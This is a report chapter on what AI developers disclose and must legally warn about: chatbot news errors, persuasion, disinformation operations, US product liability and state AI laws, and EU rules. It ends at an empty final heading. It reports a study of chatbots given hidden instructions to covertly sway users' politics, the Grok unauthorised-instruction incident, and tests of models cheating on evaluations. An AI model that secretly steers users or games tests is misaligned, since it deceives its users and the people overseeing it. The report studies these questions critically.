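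Other companies' frameworks had similar gaps. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed twelve frameworks and found that they tended to focus on set categories such as weapons and hacking. Most scored close to zero on having a process for finding risks outside those categories. Google DeepMind did the opposite of OpenAI and added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025.

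These gaps are hard to attribute to a lack of expert concern. *Unmitigated?* reports that when 272 AI specialists rated 24 risks, they put false information among the five likely to cause the most severe harm between 2025 and 2030. Company filings rarely mention harm to the information ecosystem, and US state laws on catastrophic risk mostly leave it out too.

### System cards and threat reports

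System cards now routinely include figures on false answers. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI reported that 4.8% of the model's responses contained a major factual error when it was reasoning at length, compared with 22% for an older model, o3. The test used questions typical of ChatGPT traffic and let the models search the web. These figures are useful for comparing models, but less useful to someone deciding whether to believe a particular answer, because an average doesn't show which questions the model gets wrong.

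Companies disclose what they know about disinformation mainly in threat reports, which describe the misuse they have caught. OpenAI's May 2024 report covered five covert influence operations, from Russia, China, Iran and an Israeli company. The operations had used its models for tasks such as writing comments and articles in several languages. OpenAI judged that none had gained a meaningfully larger audience by doing so. By October 2025 it had reported disrupting more than 40 networks, a figure that also includes scammers and hackers. Anthropic reported in April 2025 that a commercial operation had used Claude to run more than 100 fake personas and to decide when they should comment on, like or share other people's posts.

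These reports partly succeed in getting the right details to the right people, because platforms and researchers can use them to look for the same accounts elsewhere. But each company chooses which cases to publish and sees only what happens on its own service, so none of the reports will cover people who run downloaded models on their own computers.

Propagandists can also reach chatbot users by publishing material for chatbots to find. Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, found chatbots serving content from sanctioned Russian state outlets, according to Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026). The US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, which rates news sites, tested chatbots and search engines on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than the search engines, though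 the AI summaries above search results did worse, as Huo (2026) reports in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*. Both findings can be true, since a chatbot can link to a propaganda outlet without endorsing its claims.

### How often chatbots get the news wrong

The best-known audit of news answers comes from the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries rated more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) reports that 45% of answers had at least one significant issue. Sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, affected 31% of answers, and major inaccuracies affected 20%.

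The assistants were already improving. Security Management's *With AI News Summaries, Verify Then Trust* reports that the share of answers to the BBC's own questions with significant issues fell from 51% to 37% during 2025. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reports that the EBU was still quoting the 45% figure in July 2026, and that by then 10% of respondents to a large international survey used chatbots for news.

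Newer audits by other groups give a more mixed picture. In February 2026, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about stories the BBC had published the same day (*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, 2026). Four of the six got more than 90% right, but accuracy fell by 16 to 17% on average when the chatbots had to answer in their own words.

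Accuracy fell much further when a question contained a subtle mistake, as real users' questions might. Models that had scored 88% to 96% on normal questions scored between 19% and 70% on these, and one accepted the invented fact 64% of the time, the highest rate among them. All six did worst in Hindi, where they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. Over 70% of all errors came from failing to find the right source rather than misreading it.

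Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, ran the largest recent audit, *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). It put 3,135 questions about politics and current events to four models current in May 2026. At least one false claim appeared in 8.9% of ChatGPT's answers, 24.6% of Gemini's, 41.1% of Claude's and 42.9% of Grok's.

Those figures are less bad than they sound. Answers contained 11 to 19 checkable claims on average, and fewer than 5% of each model's claims were false. Some questions were also designed to trip the models up. The AI judge that marked the answers tended to reject claims that human fact-checkers accepted. The fact-checkers didn't agree with each other especially well either, often because they differed over how strictly to read a phrase like "most states".

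The two audits also rank the companies differently. OpenAI's GPT-5 was the least accurate of the leading models in February, and its successor GPT-5.5 was the most accurate in May. The newer model may be better, but the tests also measured different things, so neither ranking is a reliable guide to which chatbot to trust with the news.

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* covers 22 of those questions. None of the chatbots repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive ones, but some presented outdated figures as current, and several gave rules that apply in one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. A user who knew this could ask about their own part of the country and check the date of any figures.

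### How well chatbots persuade

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In three of them, people rated how much they agreed with a policy before and after discussing it by text with an AI or a human who was trying to persuade them. The human persuaders included 19 professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had paid time to prepare and could win up to £1,000. The AI still moved opinions 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters did and 5.9 points more than the canvassers did.

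The AI seems to have won by writing more in less time. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) notes that earlier experiments also suggested that the amount of factual content affects persuasion, but their results differed on whether tailoring messages to the individual helps much.

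Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people's sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what the partner said was false (a correlation of 0.05). This suggests that users can't be relied on to notice false answers.

In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to Claude raised the average gift by 21 pence compared with a chat about something else, while talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence. Among people who answered again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect on opinion had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

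All of these people had signed up for a study and sat through a sustained argument, typically for about 14 minutes. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) came closer to testing the fear that a company might secretly steer its users. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters, who spent four weeks getting used to it. For the next eight weeks, some used a version with hidden instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used the ordinary version, and some of these had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

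The single open conversation shifted support for a $1,500 monthly basic income by 21 percentage points, while eight weeks of hidden persuasion shifted it by 1 point, with a margin of error that included zero. On a more sensitive scale that combined three questions, the hidden effect was barely detectable and a tenth the size of the open one.

Part of the explanation is that the chatbot had few chances to mention basic income. The researchers added an economics story to users' daily news and suggested economic topics to discuss, but 40% of the group still never saw it mentioned. However, people who had more of these conversations did not change their minds more, so a passing remark is probably much less persuasive than an argument. People were also slightly more likely to call the hidden version biased and slightly less willing to keep using it.

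A determined company might change people's opinions more than the researchers did, because it could train the model itself to be more persuasive, whereas they only changed the chatbot's instructions. But the researchers chose a subject on which few people have firm views, and they expect opinions on a more polarised issue to be harder to shift.

### Which of these risks call for a warning?

**The case for a duty to warn is strongest for false answers.** Developers measure them, users mostly can't spot them, and users who know about the problem can check what they are told. A developer can warn people that its chatbot may go along with a mistake in their question, or that it is less reliable on news in Hindi, even though error rates vary too much between tests to give a single overall figure.

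The case for a duty to warn is weaker for disinformation, at least when the warning is for the public. OpenAI's advice in 2019 to be more sceptical of online text was reasonable, but people who become too sceptical will also stop believing things that are true. As the EBU's Jean Philip De Tender put it, people who don't know what to trust "end up trusting nothing at all". Developers have a stronger duty to tell platforms, researchers and governments about particular disinformation operations, quickly and in enough detail to act on. The public still has a claim to know how common such operations are, since voters may want to regulate them.

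Uncertainty about how much chatbots affect public opinion is a poor reason for developers to say nothing about persuasion. Even a 1-point shift could decide a close election, and until 2025 OpenAI published persuasion scores without claiming to know their effect on the country. The uncertainty is, however, a good reason not to announce that AI is about to swing elections. The experiment by Velez and colleagues suggests that such an announcement would probably be wrong about hidden persuasion of the kind they tested.

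Some of the uncertainty exists because companies hold the missing data. Outsiders can run experiments to measure how persuasive a chatbot is, but only its developer knows how often people talk to it about politics. Velez and colleagues cite figures that Anthropic published for one week in September 2026, when elections or voting came up in about 0.51% of American conversations with Claude and requests for advice on how to vote made up about 0.01%. If every developer published such figures regularly, researchers could estimate the risk much better.

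Hidden instructions are a simpler case, because a company that secretly tells its chatbot to favour one side is deceiving its users, even if it persuades few of them. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions and said it would publish them from then on. Publishing instructions is easy for a company and lets outsiders check them for political steering, although it would not reveal a bias that came from training.

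## What does the law require companies to disclose?

Courts in the United States mostly apply the law on product warnings after someone has been hurt. The injured person sues, and the court decides whether the company should have warned people. Newer laws make developers disclose some risks in advance, but the American ones mainly cover catastrophes. As a result, American law mostly does not cover misinformation that gradually harms the public.

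### Failure to warn

The usual American statement of the rule comes from the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* (1998), a summary of product liability law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics. A person who sues a company for failing to warn has to show three things:

- The risk was foreseeable.
- A reasonable warning could have reduced or avoided the harm, and the product was not reasonably safe without it.
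- The missing warning caused the injury.

In the suit over the death of a ChatGPT user with epilepsy, her parents allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that kept her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. To win a failure-to-warn claim, a family in this position would need to show that OpenAI could have foreseen people asking ChatGPT about doses, that it left out a reasonable warning, and that the user would have acted differently if she had seen one.

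Companies have several possible defences against product liability claims. Arnold & Porter's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (2026), written by lawyers who defend such cases, suggests arguing that nobody could have known of the risk at the time, that the risk was obvious, or that a warning would not have changed what the user did. The lawyers add that these claims often depend on how visible, timely and frequent the warnings were. So a sentence in the terms of service may not be enough. Companies can also blame the user. Kang's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide* (2025) reports that when the parents of a California teenager sued over his suicide, OpenAI replied that his misuse of ChatGPT had caused it.

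In April 2026 a federal judge, Richard Seeborg, refused to pause a wrongful death suit against OpenAI while similar cases went through California's state courts. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* reports that he refused partly because a failure-to-warn claim depends on the specific risks a company knew about. For example, a company might know that its chatbot could encourage self-harm without knowing that it could lead someone to attack another person.

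Courts often excuse a manufacturer if a third party misused its product in a way nobody could have foreseen. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that many AI companies publicly acknowledge the possibility of serious misuse, which makes it harder for them to call that misuse unforeseeable. A cautious lawyer might therefore want a shorter system card. But if a company knew of a danger and said nothing, the plaintiff would already have most of a failure-to-warn case.

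The duty to warn can continue after the sale. Under the Restatement, a seller must warn existing customers if a reasonable seller would do so. That depends on four conditions: the seller knows or should know of a substantial risk, it can identify the people affected and assume they are unaware of the risk, it can reach them with a warning they can act on, and the risk is serious enough to justify the effort of warning them. Not every state accepts this rule.

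A duty to warn users about risks discovered after launch suits chatbots fairly well, because the developer can quickly show a message to every user, whereas a carmaker may have to trace people who bought their cars second-hand. If the developer learned that its chatbot underestimated the severity of asthma attacks, it would struggle to argue that warning users was too hard. The developer of a model that people download and run themselves would have a stronger argument, because it may not know who they are.

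### Is a chatbot a product?

Strict product liability, which can make a company pay damages even if it was careful, applies only to products. AI companies say that they provide a service, or that a chatbot's answers are speech.

The best-known ruling on this question is *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Sewell Setzer III, aged 14, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with characters on Character.AI, an app for talking to chatbots that imitate people. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, its two founders and Google. The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a legal claim, so the ruling contains no findings about what the companies did.

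Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead in May 2025. Courts generally do not treat ideas, information or words as products, but Garcia had also complained that the app did not check users' ages, gave them no way to exclude indecent content, and had its characters imitate human mannerisms. Conway held that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from defects like these, rather than from the ideas expressed in it.

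She also found that Garcia had adequately alleged a duty of care, though not one based on custody, since the companies never had custody of Sewell as a hospital does of a patient. Under Florida law, anyone whose activity creates a foreseeable risk to others, and who can control that risk, has a duty to reduce it or take precautions. Garcia made many allegations that the companies knew of the dangers. For example, she alleged that Google refused in 2021 to release an earlier chatbot by the same founders, citing its safety and fairness policies, and that Google employees had raised concerns that users would read too much meaning into a chatbot's words.

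So the plaintiffs used the work of people trying to prevent harm to argue that the company knew about it. This is uncomfortable for ethics teams, since executives may decide it is safer not to have such concerns in writing. Plaintiffs in other cases have gone further, arguing that a company that sets up safety teams and publicly emphasises users' well-being takes on a duty to protect those users. Arnold & Porter reported in February 2026 that courts had not accepted a broad duty of this kind.

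The defendants objected to the failure-to-warn claim because Garcia had not shown that she monitored her son's use of technology or usually read software warnings. The judge replied that she did not have to show this yet and only had to allege that she would have kept him off the app if she had known of the dangers. At a trial, evidence that she had ignored a warning or already knew the risks could have defeated the claim.

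The judge was also "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech, at least at that stage. FIRE, a free-speech organisation, objects in its case page *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* that she analysed the free-speech issues only briefly, and that courts have rejected similar claims against other media for decades. The objection has some force, because a company that had to pay for every harmful sentence would probably censor many harmless ones. But it is weaker against claims about age checks or missing warnings.

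The parties announced a settlement in January 2026 on largely undisclosed terms, according to a lawyer's presentation, *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers* (Rinkerman, 2026), so no higher court will decide the matter in this case. Rinkerman also notes that the judge let claims proceed against Google as the maker of a component, which matters to any developer whose model other businesses build on.

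The argument has moved to California, where a state court brought together twelve cases about ChatGPT in February 2026. OpenAI's filings in those cases call ChatGPT a "software-based service", according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). In earlier rulings on social media, one California court treated Facebook as more like a service than a product, while a federal court looked at each feature separately. In May, Google similarly told a court that a chatbot's changing outputs are unsuitable for product liability, as Mealey's reported in *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026). By July, plaintiffs' lawyers expected the number of suits over harm from ChatGPT to grow from about two dozen to at least 50, according to Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply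 as Calif. judge maps path forward*.

Judge Conway's distinction makes claims about false answers harder to win, because a false answer is information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became severely ill after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia to decide what was safe to eat. A federal appeals court held that the information in the book was not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check it. A developer can argue that its chatbot is like an encyclopedia.

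Unlike the publisher, which did not write the book, an AI developer trains the model that writes the answer, tests it and often knows how frequently it is wrong. A user who complains that an answer was false is still in roughly the same position as the mushroom eaters. Under *Garcia*, a user has a better chance with a complaint about design and warnings, such as that the company built a chatbot that sounds equally sure when it is guessing, knew this, and did not warn users.

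Either kind of claim requires an injured person. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that injury law deals poorly with damage to the information environment and interference in elections, because these rarely cause physical injury or property damage. For example, someone who voted on the basis of an invented fact has not suffered a loss that injury law recognises.

### Tarasoff and the duty to protect

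American law does not usually require people to warn others about a third person's crimes. The main exception for therapists comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*. Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a university hospital, told his doctors that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. The doctors notified the campus police, who released him after he promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and he killed her.

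Her parents sued, and in 1976 California's Supreme Court held that a therapist's special relationship with a patient creates a duty to protect the potential victim. The duty applies even when the therapist should have recognised the danger but did not. Lior notes that the duty covers more than warnings, and that under California's present statute a therapist meets it by making reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and the police.

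The closest match among the AI cases may be one that a woman brought anonymously against OpenAI in April 2026, because she could be identified and was still in danger. She alleged that her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan threats and violence against her. The complaint, Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), includes a claim of failure to warn. OpenAI said that it had suspended the man's account when it first learned of the situation, but her lawyer said it had refused to act for months. The judge kept the account blocked and ordered OpenAI to give her lawyers copies of his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. The court made OpenAI disclose a possible danger to the person who faced it, but only after she had found out for herself and sued.

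The case over the shooting at Florida State University in April 2025 is further from *Tarasoff*. Vandana Joshi, whose husband, Tiru Chabba, died in the attack, sued OpenAI in May 2026. According to Rinkerman's summary, the complaint alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman's delusions and gave him information about weapons and the busiest time on campus. It accuses OpenAI of two failures to warn: ChatGPT did not alert a human who could have decided whether to involve the police, and OpenAI did not warn the public about the product's dangers, which allegedly include false information that appears authoritative.

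In September 2026, OpenAI asked for this case to be dismissed, arguing that it could not have known of the plan and had no duty to warn, according to Law360. Joshi's side replies that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct, Law360 reported in *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Reese Gourley, who survived the shooting, filed a separate suit in August, as Cross (2026) reported in *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*.

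OpenAI's argument is fairly strong against the first accusation. The company was not the gunman's therapist, and Joshi would have to show that it knew, or should have known, about one man's plan among an enormous number of conversations. The second accusation has a problem with causation, because a public notice that ChatGPT can give dangerous answers would hardly have kept Chabba away from the campus.

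The argument is weaker against the claim that ChatGPT itself made the attack more likely, because if Joshi can prove this, OpenAI is no longer like a bystander who failed to report somebody else's crime. Under the Florida rule that Judge Conway used, a company has a duty because it created the risk, even if it has no special relationship with anyone. But her ruling does not bind the judge in Joshi's case, and a court might still decide that the gunman's own choice was the real cause. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that American states have disagreed for years about when gun manufacturers are liable for mass shootings, and expect similar disagreement about AI.

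The suits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting also test the *Tarasoff* argument, but on facts less favourable to OpenAI, because its staff had discussed going to the police and decided against it. OpenAI denies that it owes the kind of warning a therapist owes when a patient threatens an identifiable person, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). OpenAI filed its motion to dismiss weeks before an almost unredacted version became public in December, IT之家 reports in *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026).

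OpenAI also says ChatGPT refused the attacker's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. If those figures are right, they are good evidence that the chatbot often gave her discouraging answers, and they suggest that OpenAI's systems had many signs of trouble. An automatic refusal does not mean that anyone at the company knew about a threat, but people there did look at this account.

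Lior thinks a duty to protect could be simpler than product liability, because a court would ask whether the company acted reasonably once it had enough warning signs, and could avoid deciding whether a chatbot is a product. This may be right for flagged accounts, but the duty would not help a user who receives a wrong answer about medicines and never says anything alarming.

### Deceiving consumers

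Every US state bans deceptive business practices, and its attorney general can sue on the public's behalf. A private plaintiff usually has to prove a loss. In *Garcia*, for example, the Florida court required a deceptive act, causation and actual damages. Attorneys general can often get penalties or court orders without showing that the deception injured a particular person, so consumer law is more useful against a misleading claim that affected millions of people slightly.

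On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found that the suits share the same lawyers and long identical passages. The states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims, particularly to parents, that its products were safe. They also allege that it falsely presented ChatGPT as trustworthy and reliable.

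The alleged harms include encouragement of suicide and violence, dangerous medical advice, support for delusions, bad tax advice and damage to critical thinking. The states cite whistleblowers and other people inside the company as evidence that OpenAI knew about the dangers. They also call several of OpenAI's promises a façade, including a pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research. The states will have to prove these allegations.

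Texas followed on 23 October by suing OpenAI and Sam Altman personally. The state is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to Smalley (2026), in *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety*. It also wants a court order that would bar children from ChatGPT and require a court-appointed expert to approve new models. No court had ruled on the claims when Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT* (2026) summarised them. One claim is that ChatGPT "functions unreliably while falsely representing that reliability", which comes close to treating misinformation itself as unlawful.

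Texas also treats OpenAI's alleged failure to warn as a deceptive practice. The state's consumer law covers omissions as well as false statements, but only if a company withheld something it knew in order to get people to buy. That can be difficult to prove. It is easier to test an advertised claim that a chatbot is reliable, by comparing it with the company's own error rates.

A company can therefore avoid liability under consumer law either by publishing its error rates alongside favourable claims about its products or by no longer making those claims. The second option is cheaper and leaves users no better informed. Failure-to-warn law covers companies that say nothing about a risk, so the two kinds of law are more useful together than either is alone. Florida used both when it sued OpenAI in June 2026. Rinkerman lists ten counts, including deceptive practices, fraudulent misrepresentation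 and failure to warn, and quotes the attorney general's accusation that OpenAI had been "suppressing internal safety warnings".

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of the largest models, meaning those trained using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Its heavier duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

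These large developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they test for catastrophic risks, when a risk becomes unacceptable, how they respond and who inside the company makes sure the framework is followed. They must review the framework every year and publish any important change, with reasons, within 30 days. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks and say how far outside evaluators took part. Smaller developers of such models need to publish only basic information, such as the model's intended uses and restrictions.

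Companies give some other information only to officials. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. All developers covered by the law must report a critical safety incident to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The public cannot obtain the reports through a records request, though the office will publish anonymised annual summaries from 2027.

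A developer can redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must keep the full version for five years and, as far as those concerns allow, describe what kind of information it removed and why, so that readers at least know something is missing.

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. A large developer can be penalised for failing to publish a required document, failing to report an incident, making certain false statements about catastrophic risk or breaking its own framework. For a company with $500 million in revenue, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's sales. For OpenAI or Anthropic the share is much smaller, so the embarrassment of a public lawsuit may matter more.

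**SB 53 leaves out most misinformation.** A catastrophic risk, in its definition, is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of the following:

- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
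- the model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- the model escapes the control of its developer or user.

If a chatbot's bad advice about medicines killed 60 people over a year, the deaths would not qualify, because they would be 60 separate incidents and none would involve anything on the list. A disinformation campaign that swung an election would not qualify either, because it would kill nobody and damage no property. A company would also not have to disclose that its model was extremely persuasive. Misinformation comes closest to qualifying when it is used for fraud, because theft is defined to include theft by false pretences. A model that swindled people out of more than $1 billion on its own initiative might count, if a court treated the whole fraud as one incident. The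 definition of a qualifying risk also excludes risks from information that is already publicly available in a similar form, which would rule out a good deal of false news.

The narrow definition has advantages. Officials would find it hard to judge whether a company had properly disclosed its effect on public trust, and a government that defines misinformation may be tempted to use the definition against its critics. A broader definition could also conflict with the US Constitution. An earlier California law required large social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that those requirements probably violated the companies' right to free speech. Courts might uphold a law that made developers publish error rates, since these are facts about a product, but probably not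 one that made them give their views on what counts as misinformation.

California has separate rules for **companion chatbots**, which are designed to meet people's social needs. SB 243, also in force since January 2026, requires operators to tell users that these chatbots may not be suitable for some minors. SB 53 does not require companies to warn the people at risk.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators amended it to resemble SB 53, so it also applies to large developers with more than $500 million in revenue and requires them to publish safety frameworks. The biggest difference is that companies will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that the state has already opened registration for developers. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for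 later ones.

Illinois's SB 315 is broadly similar and takes effect at the same time. It is the first state law to make large developers pay for annual independent audits, which begin in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a July 2026 briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Audits could help with a weakness of the other two laws, which largely rely on each company to describe its own compliance. But all three laws centre on catastrophic risk, so an auditor would have little reason to check how often a chatbot misreports the news.

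### The European Union

The EU's AI Act covers more models than the American laws and requires developers to give officials more information about them. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses **systemic risk**, meaning a risk large enough to affect the EU as a whole, if training it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. That is a tenth of California's threshold, and the Act sets no minimum revenue for developers.

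Developers of these models must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act gives little detail on how to meet these requirements, so the Commission had experts draw up a Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

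Signatories give the AI Office their safety frameworks and a detailed report on each model, generally by the time they release the model. The deadline for a first report of a serious incident depends on the harm: 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm, such as to someone's health.

A single death can trigger a report in Europe. If a developer had reason to think its chatbot had contributed to one user's suicide, it would have 10 days to tell the AI Office. Under SB 53 it would normally have nothing to report, because one suicide after a conversation is neither a catastrophe nor a loss of control.

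The European public gets less information than European officials do. Signatories promise to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove commercially sensitive information or anything that would undermine their safeguards. Californians have a clearer right to read a large developer's framework than Europeans do, though in practice Europeans can also read what a company publishes for California.

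The Code also comes closer to covering misinformation. It names four systemic risks that every signatory must assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It describes harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" through persuasion, deception or personalised messages that target large populations or powerful decision-makers. The manipulation does not have to cause death or property damage. The Code mentions harm to democratic processes, and influence that people cannot reasonably detect.

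This definition covers large disinformation campaigns and a chatbot that secretly steers its users' politics. OpenAI signed the Code a few months after it removed persuasion from its own safety framework, so its commitments in Europe cover a risk it no longer tracks under that framework. But most of what it tells the AI Office about that risk can stay private, so signing the Code does not give the public a replacement for the persuasion scores OpenAI used to publish.

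Ordinary false answers mostly fall outside harmful manipulation, because errors such as getting a news story wrong are not strategic. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to public health and to society as a whole, and a very widely used chatbot with a serious fault might pose such a risk. However, each company makes that judgment first, and it has an obvious interest in the outcome.

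Other parts of EU law fill some of the gap. Since August 2026 the AI Act has required companies to make sure people know when they are dealing with a chatbot, and to label deepfakes. A label helps someone who might mistake a fake video for a real one, but it doesn't help anyone judge whether a chatbot's answers are true. Under the Digital Services Act, the largest platforms and search engines, including Google Search, must assess their effects on elections and public debate and later publish the assessments. This is probably the nearest thing to a legal duty to disclose misinformation as a harm to society, but it applies to companies because they run huge platforms, not because they train AI models.

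The EU has also rewritten its **product liability rules**. The new directive applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, including AI that people use over the internet, while American courts are still arguing about whether software is one. An injured person does not have to prove that the company was careless, and can claim for medically recognised psychological harm as well as physical injury.

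Under the directive, if a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to hand over relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective, so hiding test results could be worse for the company than producing them. According to the directive's preamble, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. A developer could not just announce that its chatbot mishandles asthma attacks and do nothing more, although the philosopher John Hasnas's view of product safety would allow this.

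But the preamble also excludes information, such as the content of e-books and media files, from the meaning of "product". European courts may therefore face their own version of the mushroom case and have to decide whether a false answer is a defect in the software or merely content. The directive also does not cover purely financial losses or a voter's loss of accurate information.

### Bills before Congress

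No federal law yet sets general disclosure duties for frontier developers. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and make a developer liable for harm caused by its failure to take reasonable care over warnings. Rinkerman notes that individuals as well as attorneys general could sue under it, and that states could keep stronger protections. The bill would settle whether a chatbot is a product or a service, but an injured person would still have to prove causation.

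Three newer proposals address frontier models before they cause harm. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model, not just inform the government. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable to third parties for their models' unintended actions. None of the three would override stronger state laws, and none had passed by early December 2026.

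## What do companies disclose in practice, and what do they leave out?

AI developers publish a good deal about the risks of their models, partly because some laws now require it. They write most about severe dangers such as help with weapons, and listed companies also describe faults that could cost them money. They write much less about harm to society, including damage to the information people rely on.

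### The main documents

Most of what the public can read about an AI company's risks comes from these documents:

| Document | What it contains | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| System card | Test results, known risks and safeguards for a new model | Mainly the developer, sometimes with outside testers |
| Safety framework | Rules for testing models for severe risks, and what the developer will do if a model crosses a threshold | Mainly the developer, though California can sue a large developer that breaks its own framework |
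| Risk report | The developer's overall judgment of the severe risks from its models | The developer, in some cases followed by an outside review |
| Securities filing | Risks that could matter to investors | The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can question it, and investors can sue if it misleads them |

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes tests the company ran before release, including tests of whether the models would break its usage rules and whether they cheated to get good scores. It was Anthropic's first card with a detailed assessment of misalignment, meaning AI that acts against the goals of its designers or users. A developer chooses which results go into a card, so readers cannot tell whether it left out other tests.

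System cards also miss problems that come up between launches. Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months and now also issues separate reports on model behaviour, such as *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026).

Companies that file with the SEC must describe their material risks, including those from AI. In 2023, 12% of S&P 500 companies named AI as a material risk, and by 2025, 72% did, according to figures that Allmendinger and colleagues cite. The SEC has declined to write disclosure rules specifically for AI, so each company decides which of its AI risks are material.

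### Vague promises and missing facts

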